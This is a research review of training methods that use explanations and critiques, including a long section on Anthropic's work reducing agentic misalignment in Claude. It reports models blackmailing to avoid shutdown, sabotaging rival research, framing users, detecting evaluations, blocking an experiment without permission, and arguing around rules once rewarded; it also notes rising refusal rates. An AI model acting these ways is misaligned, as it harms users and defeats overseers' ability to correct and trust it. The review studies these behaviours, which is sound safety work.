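Just letting the model read comments and retry seldom improved its first answers more than rewards did, but on the matrix puzzles it gave nearly all of the gain. The new methods gained most on tests that closely resemble the training tasks. WritingBench is the clearest test of transfer, because the models had trained only on stories and it includes other kinds of writing. Training with second attempts as targets beat the better reward-only version by 0.42 points there, compared with 1.97 on stories.

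As a control, the researchers replaced the comments with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. This worked less well than full comments on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500, so the content of the comments mattered. But the benefit may have come from solution hints rather than explanation, because a model about thirty times larger wrote the comments, and a comment that identifies the liar in a logic puzzle also gives away part of the solution. Training Llama on the larger model's own solutions would help to separate the effects of hints and explanation, but Song and colleagues' baselines don't include this comparison.

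### Using the model as its own teacher

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, removed the stronger model. Their method, SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), gets its comments on programs from the programming environment. One comment reports a division by zero, the line where it happened and the input that caused it. The model reads this and recalculates the probability of each token in its original program. If a token becomes much less likely, it is probably part of the mistake. Training moves the model's ordinary predictions toward the ones it makes after reading the comment:

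loss = sum over the tokens of y₀ of KL(prediction from x ‖ prediction from x and c)

Both predictions also use the tokens already written. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, then adds, "Don't include n." After the model reads this, its predictions change mainly at the part of the program that sets the end of the range, so the comment corrects the answer without anyone writing a new one.

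On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, the method raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9 to 48.8 percent, compared with 41.2 percent for GRPO. The gain could not have come from a stronger model. The method worked best when the model could compare a description of its failure with a correct answer. Error messages alone brought the model to only 39.9 percent after 60 training steps. A correct solution from the model's other attempts gave 42.6 percent, and both together gave 48.3 percent.

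The method's results also depended on model size. It only slightly outperformed GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, presumably because a small model learns little from reading an error message.

These results provide little evidence about transfer, because the model was trained and evaluated on the same problems. The researchers used half of each problem's tests during training and all of them for the final score. The average score on four measures unrelated to programming fell from 43.5 to 42.4, slightly less than with GRPO, where it fell to 41.8.

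*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (October 2026) reexamines SDPO and a related method on programming, science, tool use and mathematics, using models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The gains did not consistently extend to unseen problems. The paper attributes them largely to overfitting or to the transfer of reasoning habits the model already had, rather than to effective use of the extra information. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) found improvements only under narrow conditions. Otherwise, the models wrote longer answers without benefit, gradually got worse or collapsed.

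Part of the trouble may be that the model stops expressing doubt. When it learns from a teacher that already knows what went wrong, it may pick up the teacher's confidence without having the teacher's information. Hübotter and colleagues' models wrote answers less than a third as long as those from GRPO, with less circling and fewer interjections such as "Wait", which they count as an advantage. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that expressions of doubt are mostly redundant on familiar, repetitive tasks but become more useful as tasks become more varied.

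An explanation may help more when the raw outcome is uninformative. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), the teacher copy of an agent sees the immediate result of an action, the final outcome and a written diagnosis. Removing the result and the outcome lowered performance by 1.0 point, while keeping only the immediate result lowered it by 4.5 points. Users also supply explanations in ordinary conversation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes training on follow-up messages, such as a complaint that the user had asked for only a yes or no.

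### Training a model to write critiques

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained a student model to write a critique when given a question and an answer. They took 50,000 questions with unreliable answers from WebInstruct, a dataset drawn from educational and quiz websites. GPT-4o wrote the target critiques and judged about 56 percent of the answers correct. At test time, the student answered new questions directly.

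Three other training sets of the same size contained, respectively, unchecked WebInstruct answers, answers that GPT-4o had judged correct, and GPT-4o's own answers. Such answers usually include working, so the experiment compares critiques with solutions, not reasons with bare labels. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training target | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
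|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Unchecked answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Verified answers | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Training on critiques beat training on the best set of answers by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points. The researchers chose which version of each model to report by its score on MATH-500, a sample from one of the six benchmarks. That choice doesn't explain the result, because with that benchmark excluded, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scores 6.6 points higher when trained on critiques than when trained on GPT-4o's answers.

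Most of these results are in-distribution by subject, since 65 percent of WebInstruct is mathematics. On tests that include other sciences, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 31.0 to 39.4 percent on GPQA and from 39.3 to 47.5 percent on MMLU-Pro. But the training set also includes physics and chemistry, and the paper compares these scores with those of models trained on other data, not with its own models trained on answers. MT-Bench, which rates conversation, and IFEval, which checks whether a response follows instructions about its form, are better tests of transfer. The critique model scored 6.49 on MT-Bench, against 5.41 for the best model trained on answers. On IFEval's strict measure, it led by only 0.7 points, 33.5 to 32.8 percent.

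GPT-4o's knowledge can't fully explain the gain from critiques, because GPT-4o also wrote one set of the answers. Critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini still gave 52.0 percent, slightly more than GPT-4o's answers. But the choice of critic mattered, since switching to GPT-4o-mini lowered the score by 5.1 points, almost as much as the 6.7 points gained by replacing answers with critiques. Length explains little, since a set of shorter critiques gave 55.2 percent. It is unclear which part of a critique helps, because a critique of a wrong solution often works out the right one, and Wang and colleagues did not try bare verdicts or critiques written for other questions.

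Learning to criticize did not teach the model to judge its own answers reliably. When it reviewed and revised them at test time, it did worse than when it answered directly, because it missed real errors and rejected correct solutions. Song and colleagues had more success training a model to predict comments on its own attempts. Their model then improved its answers over a few rounds of self-criticism.

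Their table also compares two uses of the same comments. Predicting the comment worked better than learning from the second attempt on most of the puzzles and mathematics tests, but worse on writing. Song and colleagues point out that a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts needs about a hundred attempts to produce one success, while every failure comes with a comment to predict.

For agents, the critic's knowledge seems to matter more than the instructions it receives. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) trained agents on critiques by an expert model that could see the correct actions and the evaluation criteria. Hiding this information from the expert reduced the agents' success by 7.5 percent on average. Replacing the expert's detailed instructions with minimal ones preserved most of the performance. An uninformed critic can still write a fluent explanation, so the drop in success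 is evidence that good phrasing alone is not enough.

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, in *Critique-Coder*, train a model without critiques from a stronger writer. The model writes its own critique of a program and earns a reward only if its final true-or-false verdict is right. Replacing 20 percent of ordinary reinforcement learning data with such tasks improved results on every benchmark they tested, including logic problems outside programming. Their 8-billion-parameter model passed 60 percent on LiveCodeBench v5. The critique is the model's own chain of thought and the verdict is a bare label, so the transfer to logic came from practice at judging solutions, without anyone supplying an explanation.

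### Reading critiques only during training

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* that a model trained to write critiques drifts away from the format of an answer and loses general abilities. In their method, the student answers a question, and a teacher criticizes the answer and writes a better one. The student then learns to write the better answer, rather than the critique, from the question, its own answer and the critique.

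Their main experiment used 100,000 WebInstruct questions, with Llama-3.1-8B Instruct as the student and Llama-3.3-70B Instruct as the teacher. The run with GPT-4o's critiques used Wang and colleagues' 50,000 examples. HumanEval tests programming, which the training data did not include. Two of the general reasoning averages, recalculated from the individual scores, differ slightly from the paper's.

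| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning | IFEval | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 29.9 | 76.9 | 59.7 |
| Dataset answers | 35.5 | 31.6 | 76.6 | 57.8 |
| Teacher's answers | 43.7 | 31.9 | 77.5 | 58.7 |
| Writing the teacher's critiques | 41.5 | 32.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Writing GPT-4o's critiques | 43.5 | 35.4 | 55.6 | 60.3 |
| Reading critiques, writing refined answers | 46.9 | 36.7 | 76.1 | 64.6 |

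The fall on IFEval from 76.9 to 55.6 percent supports the claim of format drift. It is compatible with the small improvement Wang and colleagues found on the same test, because they started from a base model with little ability to follow instructions. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues started from a model that could already follow instructions and could lose that ability. Their training loss also jumps when critique writing begins, as one would expect from a sudden change of format.

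The evidence for the broader charge is weaker. The model trained to write critiques lost 3 to 4 points on two reasoning tests, but it lost almost nothing on a test of truthfulness and gained slightly in programming. The models compared differ in their teacher and number of examples as well as their training target. The learning rate also matters. At the rate Wang and colleagues used, five times higher than in the table, training to write critiques lowered scores by 9.2 points on average, and training to read them lowered scores by 2.6.

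Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained both ways with critiques from the same teacher, S1.1-32B. It averaged 49.0 percent after training to read the critiques and 42.2 percent after training to write them. (The paper prints 46.9 for the writing average, but its five scores average 42.2.) This favors reading, though only the students that read critiques also trained on the teacher's refined answers.

To test whether the critique itself helped, the researchers kept the student's answers and the refined answers fixed for about 10,000 problems and changed only the critique. The table shows accuracy averaged over three runs.

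| Critique in the training input | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About this answer | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| From an unrelated problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
| The same general sentence every time | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |

This is the best control in any of these studies of feedback. The stronger model's answers are the same in all three rows, so the differences must come from the critiques. Relevant critiques gave the highest scores on every test, but by small margins. On MATH-500, by far the largest test, they beat the general, uninformative sentence by 1.5 points. The 5-point gain on AMC23 amounts to two of its 40 problems. Swapped critiques did worse than the general sentence, which suggests that the student had learned to use what it read and that irrelevant text misled it.

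Leaving the critique out appears to lower scores far more. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues report a drop of up to 114 percent on AMC23. A drop can't exceed 100 percent, so the figure must be the difference as a percentage of the lower score. If it refers to the main Llama result of 37.5 percent, the model trained without critiques scored about 17.5, less than the 22.5 it scored before training. A fixed sentence is the fairer comparison because it keeps the input format the same.

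*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained with critiques in their input may follow incorrect ones. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that an even mix of correct and incorrect student answers gave the best results, averaging 39.9 percent, against 36.8 percent when all the answers were incorrect. In their case studies, the trained model ignored nonsensical critiques that derailed the original model.

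Some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning at test time. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the trained Llama model wrote 2,110 words on average, up from 477, and solved 5 of 30 problems on its first attempt, up from 1. With 32 attempts at each problem, the original model solved nearly as many as the trained model, 36.7 percent compared with 37.8 percent.

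## Anthropic's test of ethical reasons against correct actions

Good conduct is harder to teach by example than mathematics, where an answer key is enough to mark a problem and the next problem will be much like the last. A developer wants a model to behave well even in situations that nobody thought to put in the training set. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has compared training on correct actions alone with training on correct actions plus ethical reasoning. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues reported the results in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026).

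### The problem and the three tests

The work was a response to simulations that the company had described in 2025 in *Agentic Misalignment*. Models from many developers sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Such a simulation is a honeypot evaluation, a staged scenario that gives a model an opportunity to act badly for its own or its goal's sake. Kutasov and colleagues average the results of three:

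- In the blackmail scenario, the model works as an assistant at a fictional company. It learns that the company is about to shut it down, and it has found compromising information about someone involved, such as evidence of an affair.
- In the research sabotage scenario, the model can damage the work of a competing AI. One version concerns cancer research.
- In the third scenario, the model can frame a user for serious crimes in order to gain something such as wealth or power.

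The misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the model takes the harmful action. Claude Sonnet 4, used in most of the experiments, averaged 22 percent. The larger Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96 percent of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work. Anthropic had not seen such behavior in real use.

These models had the relevant moral concepts. In one transcript, a model with the goal of serving American interests writes that using an affair as leverage could count as blackmail. It calls this a gray area and goes ahead, because it could not serve the goal if it were shut down. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with a later model, reports that earlier models often acknowledged that blackmail was unethical and then decided that it was justified.

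Kutasov and colleagues concluded that such behavior came from a gap in the safety training, rather than from some part of the training that had rewarded it. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, while in the simulations the model uses tools and acts alone. With little training for that situation, they argue, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as AIs in such stories do. In the cancer research scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that good behavior was partly tied to the Claude character that safety training had shaped.

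### Declining with and without ethical reasoning

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of training scenarios much like the tests, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The model responded to them, and another model filtered out the transcripts in which it chose the unethical option. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts lowered the misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 percent, even though they all showed the model refusing an unethical option very similar to those in the tests. Choosing transcripts by the score of a preference model, which predicts which responses people would prefer, worked even less well.

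Next, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt, the text that sets out a model's role, and sampled new responses. The instruction encouraged the model to think about its values. They again kept only transcripts in which the model declined the harmful action. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned to respond this way without being told to.

| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
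|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, model declines under the best added instruction | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The results were similar when the researchers repeated part of the comparison with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every set, so the number of examples does not explain the difference between 15 and 3 percent. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on aligned behavior helps, and that it helps more when the model also displays admirable reasoning for that behavior.

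The plain transcripts may have changed the model so little because they contained almost nothing new. The model wrote them itself, and it already declined most of the time. If it declined in 78 percent of the training scenarios, as it did in the tests, then learning to decline every time, with no other change, would make each transcript 1/0.78 times as likely as before. That would lower the total loss on a transcript, which averages about 3,000 tokens, by only −log 0.78, or 0.25. Responses sampled under an extra instruction differ from the model's usual ones throughout, so training on them changes the model more, whether or not the changes concern ethics.

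### What changed along with the reasons

In the technical post, the researchers sample new responses for the second set, so the actions can differ as well as the reasons for them. Anthropic's shorter account instead describes the second set as the same responses rewritten to include deliberation, which would be close to a test of adding reasons.

The best instruction makes such differences likely. It tells the model to acknowledge uncertainty, act openly, keep to society's rules and oppose deception. If a rule seems unjust, the model should argue for changing it but leave the final decision to people. Much of the instruction covers what to do rather than how to justify it, so a model trained on responses to it may simply learn to follow it even when it is absent.

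Two published excerpts show the difference. With the added instruction, a model that handles security faces replacement because of an unfair performance measure. It considers altering the data but rejects this as falsification, and instead plans to finish its urgent tasks, document the problem, say openly that the measure is flawed, and use the proper channels. Without the instruction, a model that assesses damaged ships could sabotage a rival system with a poor safety record. It refuses because sabotage would compromise its integrity and might have unpredictable effects.

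The second model also gives reasons, though fewer, so the plain transcripts are not bare labels. The experiment compares brief ethical reasoning with fuller reasoning, and the fuller reasoning comes with more constructive conduct.

Another instruction, which had no ethical content, told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals and to consider its own long-term interests. This instruction makes a model behave worse, yet Kutasov and colleagues report that placing it before highly aligned responses in training lowers the misalignment rate by more. The model would then be learning to behave well under pressure to misbehave, rather than learning why blackmail is wrong. If they instead deleted this instruction before training, as they did with the others, the filter would have kept only the responses in which the model resisted it. Either way, an instruction can improve the training data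 even if it doesn't prompt the model to give reasons.

A cleaner test would delete the ethical reasoning from the best instruction's responses and leave the actions unchanged. Another would move the reasoning to a different scenario, as Kapusuzoglu and colleagues did with critiques. Kutasov and colleagues report neither test, though de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tried a related control on small models in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*.

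### Advising someone else in a dilemma

Training on near copies of a test makes the test less informative, because a model can learn to recognize blackmail scenarios and behave well in them while remaining just as likely to act badly elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues therefore wanted training data that looked quite different from the test. In their "difficult advice" set, the user faces the dilemma of whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the model only gives advice.

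In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid must get human approval for any defensive measure that might affect more than 10 percent of the network. Attacks now move faster than the analysts can follow, but in 2019 an automated response accidentally cut off 47,000 customers. The architect asks whether to raise the threshold for automated responses. Claude declines to name a figure because the choice depends on knowledge of the grid that it lacks and should involve the people responsible for operations. It suggests immediate automatic action for low-impact measures that are easy to reverse, and human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service.

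The replies follow Anthropic's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should think and behave. The data came from six steps:

1. The researchers divide the constitution into sections that separate prompts can address.
2. Claude invents scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafts the prompt.
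4. Claude reviews and improves it, for instance by removing background that a real user would not supply.
5. Claude replies under an added instruction to respond in line with the constitution.
6. Claude reads the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrites the reply to fit that section as closely as possible.

Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well on the honeypots as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot data, about 28 times as much. The researchers used Sonnet 4 to write and rewrite the data and then trained Sonnet 4 on it, so the gain could not have come from a stronger teacher, as in Hübotter and colleagues' method. But the copy that wrote the data had access to the constitution, which the training examples left out.

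The researchers also tested the procedure with individual steps removed. When they skipped improving the prompts, the misalignment rate was 2 percent, which is within the margin of error. When they skipped the final rewrite, it was 19 percent, so most of the procedure's benefit disappeared.

This result is surprising if only the reasons matter, because the first-draft replies already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution and presumably contained explanations as well as advice. Kutasov and colleagues see the result as evidence for the value of high-quality responses. The rewrite could have improved the reasons, but it could also have changed the advice, made the tone more consistent or removed occasional bad recommendations. Comparing replies with the same advice but different reasons would help distinguish these possibilities.

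Results outside the honeypots favor the advice data more clearly. The researchers ran an older version of their automated alignment assessment, a broader set of simulated interactions in which another model looks for bad behavior. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior, ahead of models trained on about 30 million and 85 million tokens of honeypots. Training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment on these broader measures.

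The larger honeypot set appears to have used the same method that brought out reasoning about values. If so, ethical reasoning did not produce broad transfer by itself, and the kind of situation also mattered. A model trained on similar temptations can learn the narrow rule "refuse when someone offers me a way to save myself", but that rule is of little use in giving advice about power grids and copyright disputes. However, the advice set differs from the honeypots in subject, length, role and method of rewriting, and no experiment varied these one at a time.

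### Reasons in the visible reply

Claude models can reason in a separate text before they reply, which Anthropic calls extended thinking. The researchers switched this off for all the honeypot and advice data, so the "reasoning" in their results is the explanation in the visible reply. They did not train the model on any hidden chain of thought.

This still does not show when the reasons have their effect. In the blackmail scenario, one model trained on the advice data listed five options, including blackmail, raising legitimate concerns with management, and compliance. It rejected blackmail as manipulative, noted that leadership had approved the shutdown, and chose to comply. The model reasoned before it acted, so its training may have changed its inclinations or only taught it to stop and write an analysis.

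Earlier experiments tested whether a model depended on writing out its reasons by having it give its label before its rationale. The equivalent test here would make the trained model choose an action immediately, with no analysis. If the misalignment rate stayed near 1 percent, training on reasons would have changed what the model was disposed to do. A large rise would mean the model still depended on working through the case. This would matter in practice because an agent often makes many small decisions without writing out its deliberation before each one.

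### Rewarding good conduct in varied situations

Reinforcement learning can reward good conduct without giving a written reason for it. Kutasov and colleagues took environments of this kind, in which a user makes a harmful request, and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts without changing the request. The tools were never useful for the task, but mixing in these environments still made the honeypot scores improve somewhat faster, so part of the earlier failure came from a lack of variety.

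A larger OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), supports the point more strongly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (remaining open to correction and shutdown). A language model wrote conversations that tested each trait in twelve domains. For example, one conversation testing careful planning might concern withdrawal from a medication, and another a risky firmware update. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, and these determined the reward.

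They trained one model with such conversations as 5 percent of its reinforcement learning data, and a second with the same amount of computation on the standard data alone. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. They also used 53 evaluations built independently of this data, covering deception, cheating on tasks, safety and health. The first model did better on 44 of them, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

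Two further experiments tested transfer between subjects. A model whose special data excluded health and science still improved on health and mental health evaluations. Another model received only health conversations and improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including several unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating.

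Jagadeesh and colleagues then kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits produced significant gains on seven. The situations alone were therefore not enough to produce those gains. The advice experiments have no comparable control, such as training on the same dilemmas with replies that are merely helpful.

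Part of the improvement came from greater caution. On the alignment evaluations, the trained model refused 23.9 percent of requests, compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. To account for this, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused. The trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

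That average overstates transfer, because seven of the twenty evaluations test the traits that the researchers rewarded. On the other thirteen, the average gain is 0.061. The gain is close to zero for deception in the chain of thought and for scheming, the covert pursuit of other goals, and refusals probably account for much of any improvement on those two. On the 16 of 53 evaluations that use prompts from real users, the average gain was 3.6 points. This gain makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to behave well in obvious tests, but it is smaller than the gain on the full set.

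The researchers also tried to undo the training by fine-tuning the model on bad medical advice. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for another model. The second model had received no reinforcement learning of this kind, so the difference may come from reinforcement learning in general.

Broad transfer evidently doesn't require training examples with written ethical reasons. The model received only a score, though it may have developed reasons of its own. One of the rewarded traits was making its assumptions and uncertainty visible. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not compare scores with explanations, so their experiment does not settle how much reasons help. It does support another explanation for the advice data's success, which is that both projects trained models on careful judgment in varied and difficult situations.

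### How later Claude models behaved

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment evaluation. The company has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on all its production models since Opus 4.5. These models were trained with a combination of better replies, documents about the constitution and more varied reinforcement learning, so their scores don't isolate the effect of ethical reasons.

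The earliest good results are the least informative about transfer. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that Anthropic trained on the synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action only twice in about 52,000 prompts from the evaluation suite, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

Sonnet 4.5 was also much more likely than its predecessors to consider that it might be in a test. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, gives this as the reason Anthropic declined to publish that model's full results on the suite. Haiku 4.5 often mentioned that it might be in a test, and Anthropic suspected that it recognized tests even when it didn't mention them. A perfect score from such a model is weak evidence of how it would behave in real situations. In the original 2025 experiments,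 a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real.

Claude models have continued to recognize evaluations. According to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that model could often distinguish evaluations from real use without saying so. Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but Anthropic found that it mentioned being in an evaluation significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties.

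Results are more mixed in new scenarios than in the old suite. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed models in a fictional AI laboratory as research agents. The team was about to remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and the agent had already objected. In 100 runs, five Claude models, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, never covertly sabotaged the experiment, but in 39 runs they blocked or changed it without permission and told the team what they had done. The number ranged from 2 of 20 runs for Opus 4.7 to 13 of 20 for Opus 4.6.

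Anthropic's training can't be the whole cause of these interventions, because models from OpenAI, Google and other developers also intervened openly. Still, a model that takes ethical reasons seriously might be expected to act on them in this way, even against its instructions. Lynch and colleagues found the scenario by searching for failures, partly with Opus 4.5, and warn against using it to rank models.

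Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited set of failures and that they experimented mainly on small and medium-sized Claude models. They cannot fully explain why their methods work, and they say other companies may get different results. They do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

### Attempts to repeat the comparison

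No other group appears to have repeated the honeypot comparison that produced the 15 and 3 percent figures, and the published blackmail scenario is now a poor basis for repeating it. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a very small rerun on models including Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and concludes that a real test needs harder, less public scenarios.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran the closest test in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, though it isn't fully independent because Roger works at Anthropic. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions with the same five rules, including rules to avoid harm and be honest. The first gives no reason for the rules. The second says the model must follow them because the constitution assigns them. The third derives the other four rules from a rule to favor America. For example, it says the model should avoid harm because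 America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

Each model went through document training, fine-tuning on example responses and reinforcement learning. On the agentic misalignment evaluation, the model given no reason and the model given the assigned reason both took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model. The model given a reason based on a value took them about as often as the original. This is weak evidence for giving a substantive reason, but none of the constitutions clearly improved on the original model. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, so the differences may be due to chance.

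The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that had been turned into mathematics problems. All three began answering them and became about equally harmful. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". After the same training, the original model produced such arguments in only 34 percent of its harmful answers. Learning to reason about rules had given all three models a way to argue around them once training rewarded it. Models trained on the value-based reason did this about as often as the others.

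These results don't contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who make no claim about training that rewards the opposite behavior. The reasons also differ greatly. The replies in the advice data discuss the interests and risks in a particular case, while the third constitution gives the same rather odd national purpose as the reason for every rule. A model could learn to repeat that purpose, as this one did when asked to explain its choices, without the purpose helping it decide what counts as harm.

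## Small tests of stating the reason for a behavior

Adding long ethical replies to a training set changes many things at once, so the honeypot results don't show which changes mattered. Varying one thing at a time is easier with simpler behaviors and smaller models. De la Fuente and Conmy trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen models on three behaviors: putting answers in a box, showing concern for animals, and arguing against their own shutdown.

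### Boxing every answer

Models that solve mathematics problems often put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around it. The researchers wanted a model to do this with every answer, whatever the question. Few people would want that in practice, but it stands in for habits a developer might want everywhere, such as a customer-service assistant always naming its company.

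GPT-4.1 wrote 150 elementary word problems, each with a short worked solution ending in a boxed answer. In one, Sara buys 3 packs of 8 pencils, and the boxed answer is 24. All 150 examples fit both the rule of boxing only answers to mathematics problems and the rule of boxing every answer. To see which rule Qwen3-4B had learned, the researchers tested it on about 350 questions from seven other domains, including gifts, food and technical help.

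| Training response | Non-mathematical answers boxed |
|---|---|
| Worked solution only | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in `\boxed{}`", then the solution | 94.5% |
| The same, with the boxed answer left out of the loss | 97.4% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems", then the solution | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question", then the solution | 44.5% |
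| Other neutral sentences, then the solution | 21.5% to 24.7% |

The model mostly learned the narrow rule from worked solutions alone, but with one added sentence it behaved almost as if it had learned the broad rule.

Training with the boxed answer left out of the loss showed that the model doesn't need direct practice at writing boxes. Qwen3-4B presumably already knew how to write them. It seems to have learned to write the policy sentence and then continue consistently with it. Placing the sentence at the start of a response at test time also makes boxing more likely. Without any training, six much larger open models also boxed more answers in the named category when their responses began with an instruction such as "box gifts only", though some kept boxing mathematics after an instruction not to.

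In another control, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a slightly newer model, on 750 examples with a paraphrase of the policy anywhere in the first five sentences. The model boxed 95.6 percent of non-mathematical answers, so the policy doesn't have to open the response. But the model still learned to write the policy somewhere, and De la Fuente and Conmy report no test in which a trained model had to answer without it. If boxing fell back to about 10 percent in such a test, training would have taught the model little more than to remind itself of the rule.

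The policy sentence is hardly a reason, because it describes what the model always does and not why. "I box my answers so that a program can find them" would be a reason, and a model could use it to work out that a poem needs no box. The policy sentence would not meet Lampinen and colleagues' stricter definition of an explanation either. De la Fuente and Conmy call it a deliberately weak analogue of the reasoning in Kutasov and colleagues' data. The word "always" is probably the useful part, because it settles how far the rule extends.

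### What the neutral sentences did

The sentence about a larger set of problems doesn't mention boxes, yet it produced more than half of the gain. De la Fuente and Conmy say they cannot explain this. They suggest that the sentence may lead the model to treat a request for gift advice as a problem that needs a formatted answer, so they don't count it as inert. The ranking of the fillers fits this suggestion, since the sentence about effort shares its first four words with the policy but did worse than the sentence about problems, which shares none.

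The fillers may also have a more mechanical effect. Every training response that opens with a given sentence ends in a box, so a model that writes the same sentence in reply to a question about gifts has recreated part of its training situation and is more likely to end with a box. Any fixed sentence should have this effect to some extent, which could be why even the weakest fillers doubled the rate of boxing. It can't explain why one filler did three times as well as another. A simple check would be to put each filler at the start of the untrained model's responses. If the sentence about problems already led to more boxes there, its advantage would come from what the model knew before training.

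Without any fillers, stating the policy would have appeared to add 84 percentage points. The policy's content added 32 points when measured against the best filler and 73 against the worst. One filler isn't enough, because the choice of sentence can more than double the estimate. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues used a single general sentence as the neutral text in their critique experiment, and another sentence might have given a different margin.

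Anthropic's comparison of 15 and 3 percent did not include a filler condition, and the boxing result can't be used to estimate how much filler would have achieved there. A format that the model already associates with problem sets may be unusually easy to trigger, and there is no obvious similar shortcut to refusing blackmail.

### Stating the policy in separate texts

In the boxing experiment, the model can read the policy in its own response before it answers. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) tested statements that a model sees only during training, in separate texts. They also made the statements and the demonstrations point to different behavior.

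Their demonstrations showed Llama-2 7B Chat refusing medical questions and answering practical ones. Asked about an infected ear, the assistant begins with "Sorry", and asked about a broken chair, it begins with "Sure". The researchers held out four body parts and four objects. For half of these, separate statements said that the assistant should answer questions about them, and for the other half, that it should refuse. GPT-4 wrote 200 phrasings of each kind of statement. The measure is how far the statements moved the model's first word:

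effect = log(p(Sure) ÷ p(Sorry)) with the statements − log(p(Sure) ÷ p(Sorry)) without them

The researchers reversed the sign of the effect for statements that recommended refusal. Over 20 runs, the average effect was 0.58, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. The paper equates this with a rise from 1 to 3 percent in the chance of an answer. By the formula, though, an effect of 0.58 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise a 1 percent chance to only 1.8 percent. The statements had a detectable influence, but the model still refused nearly every time.

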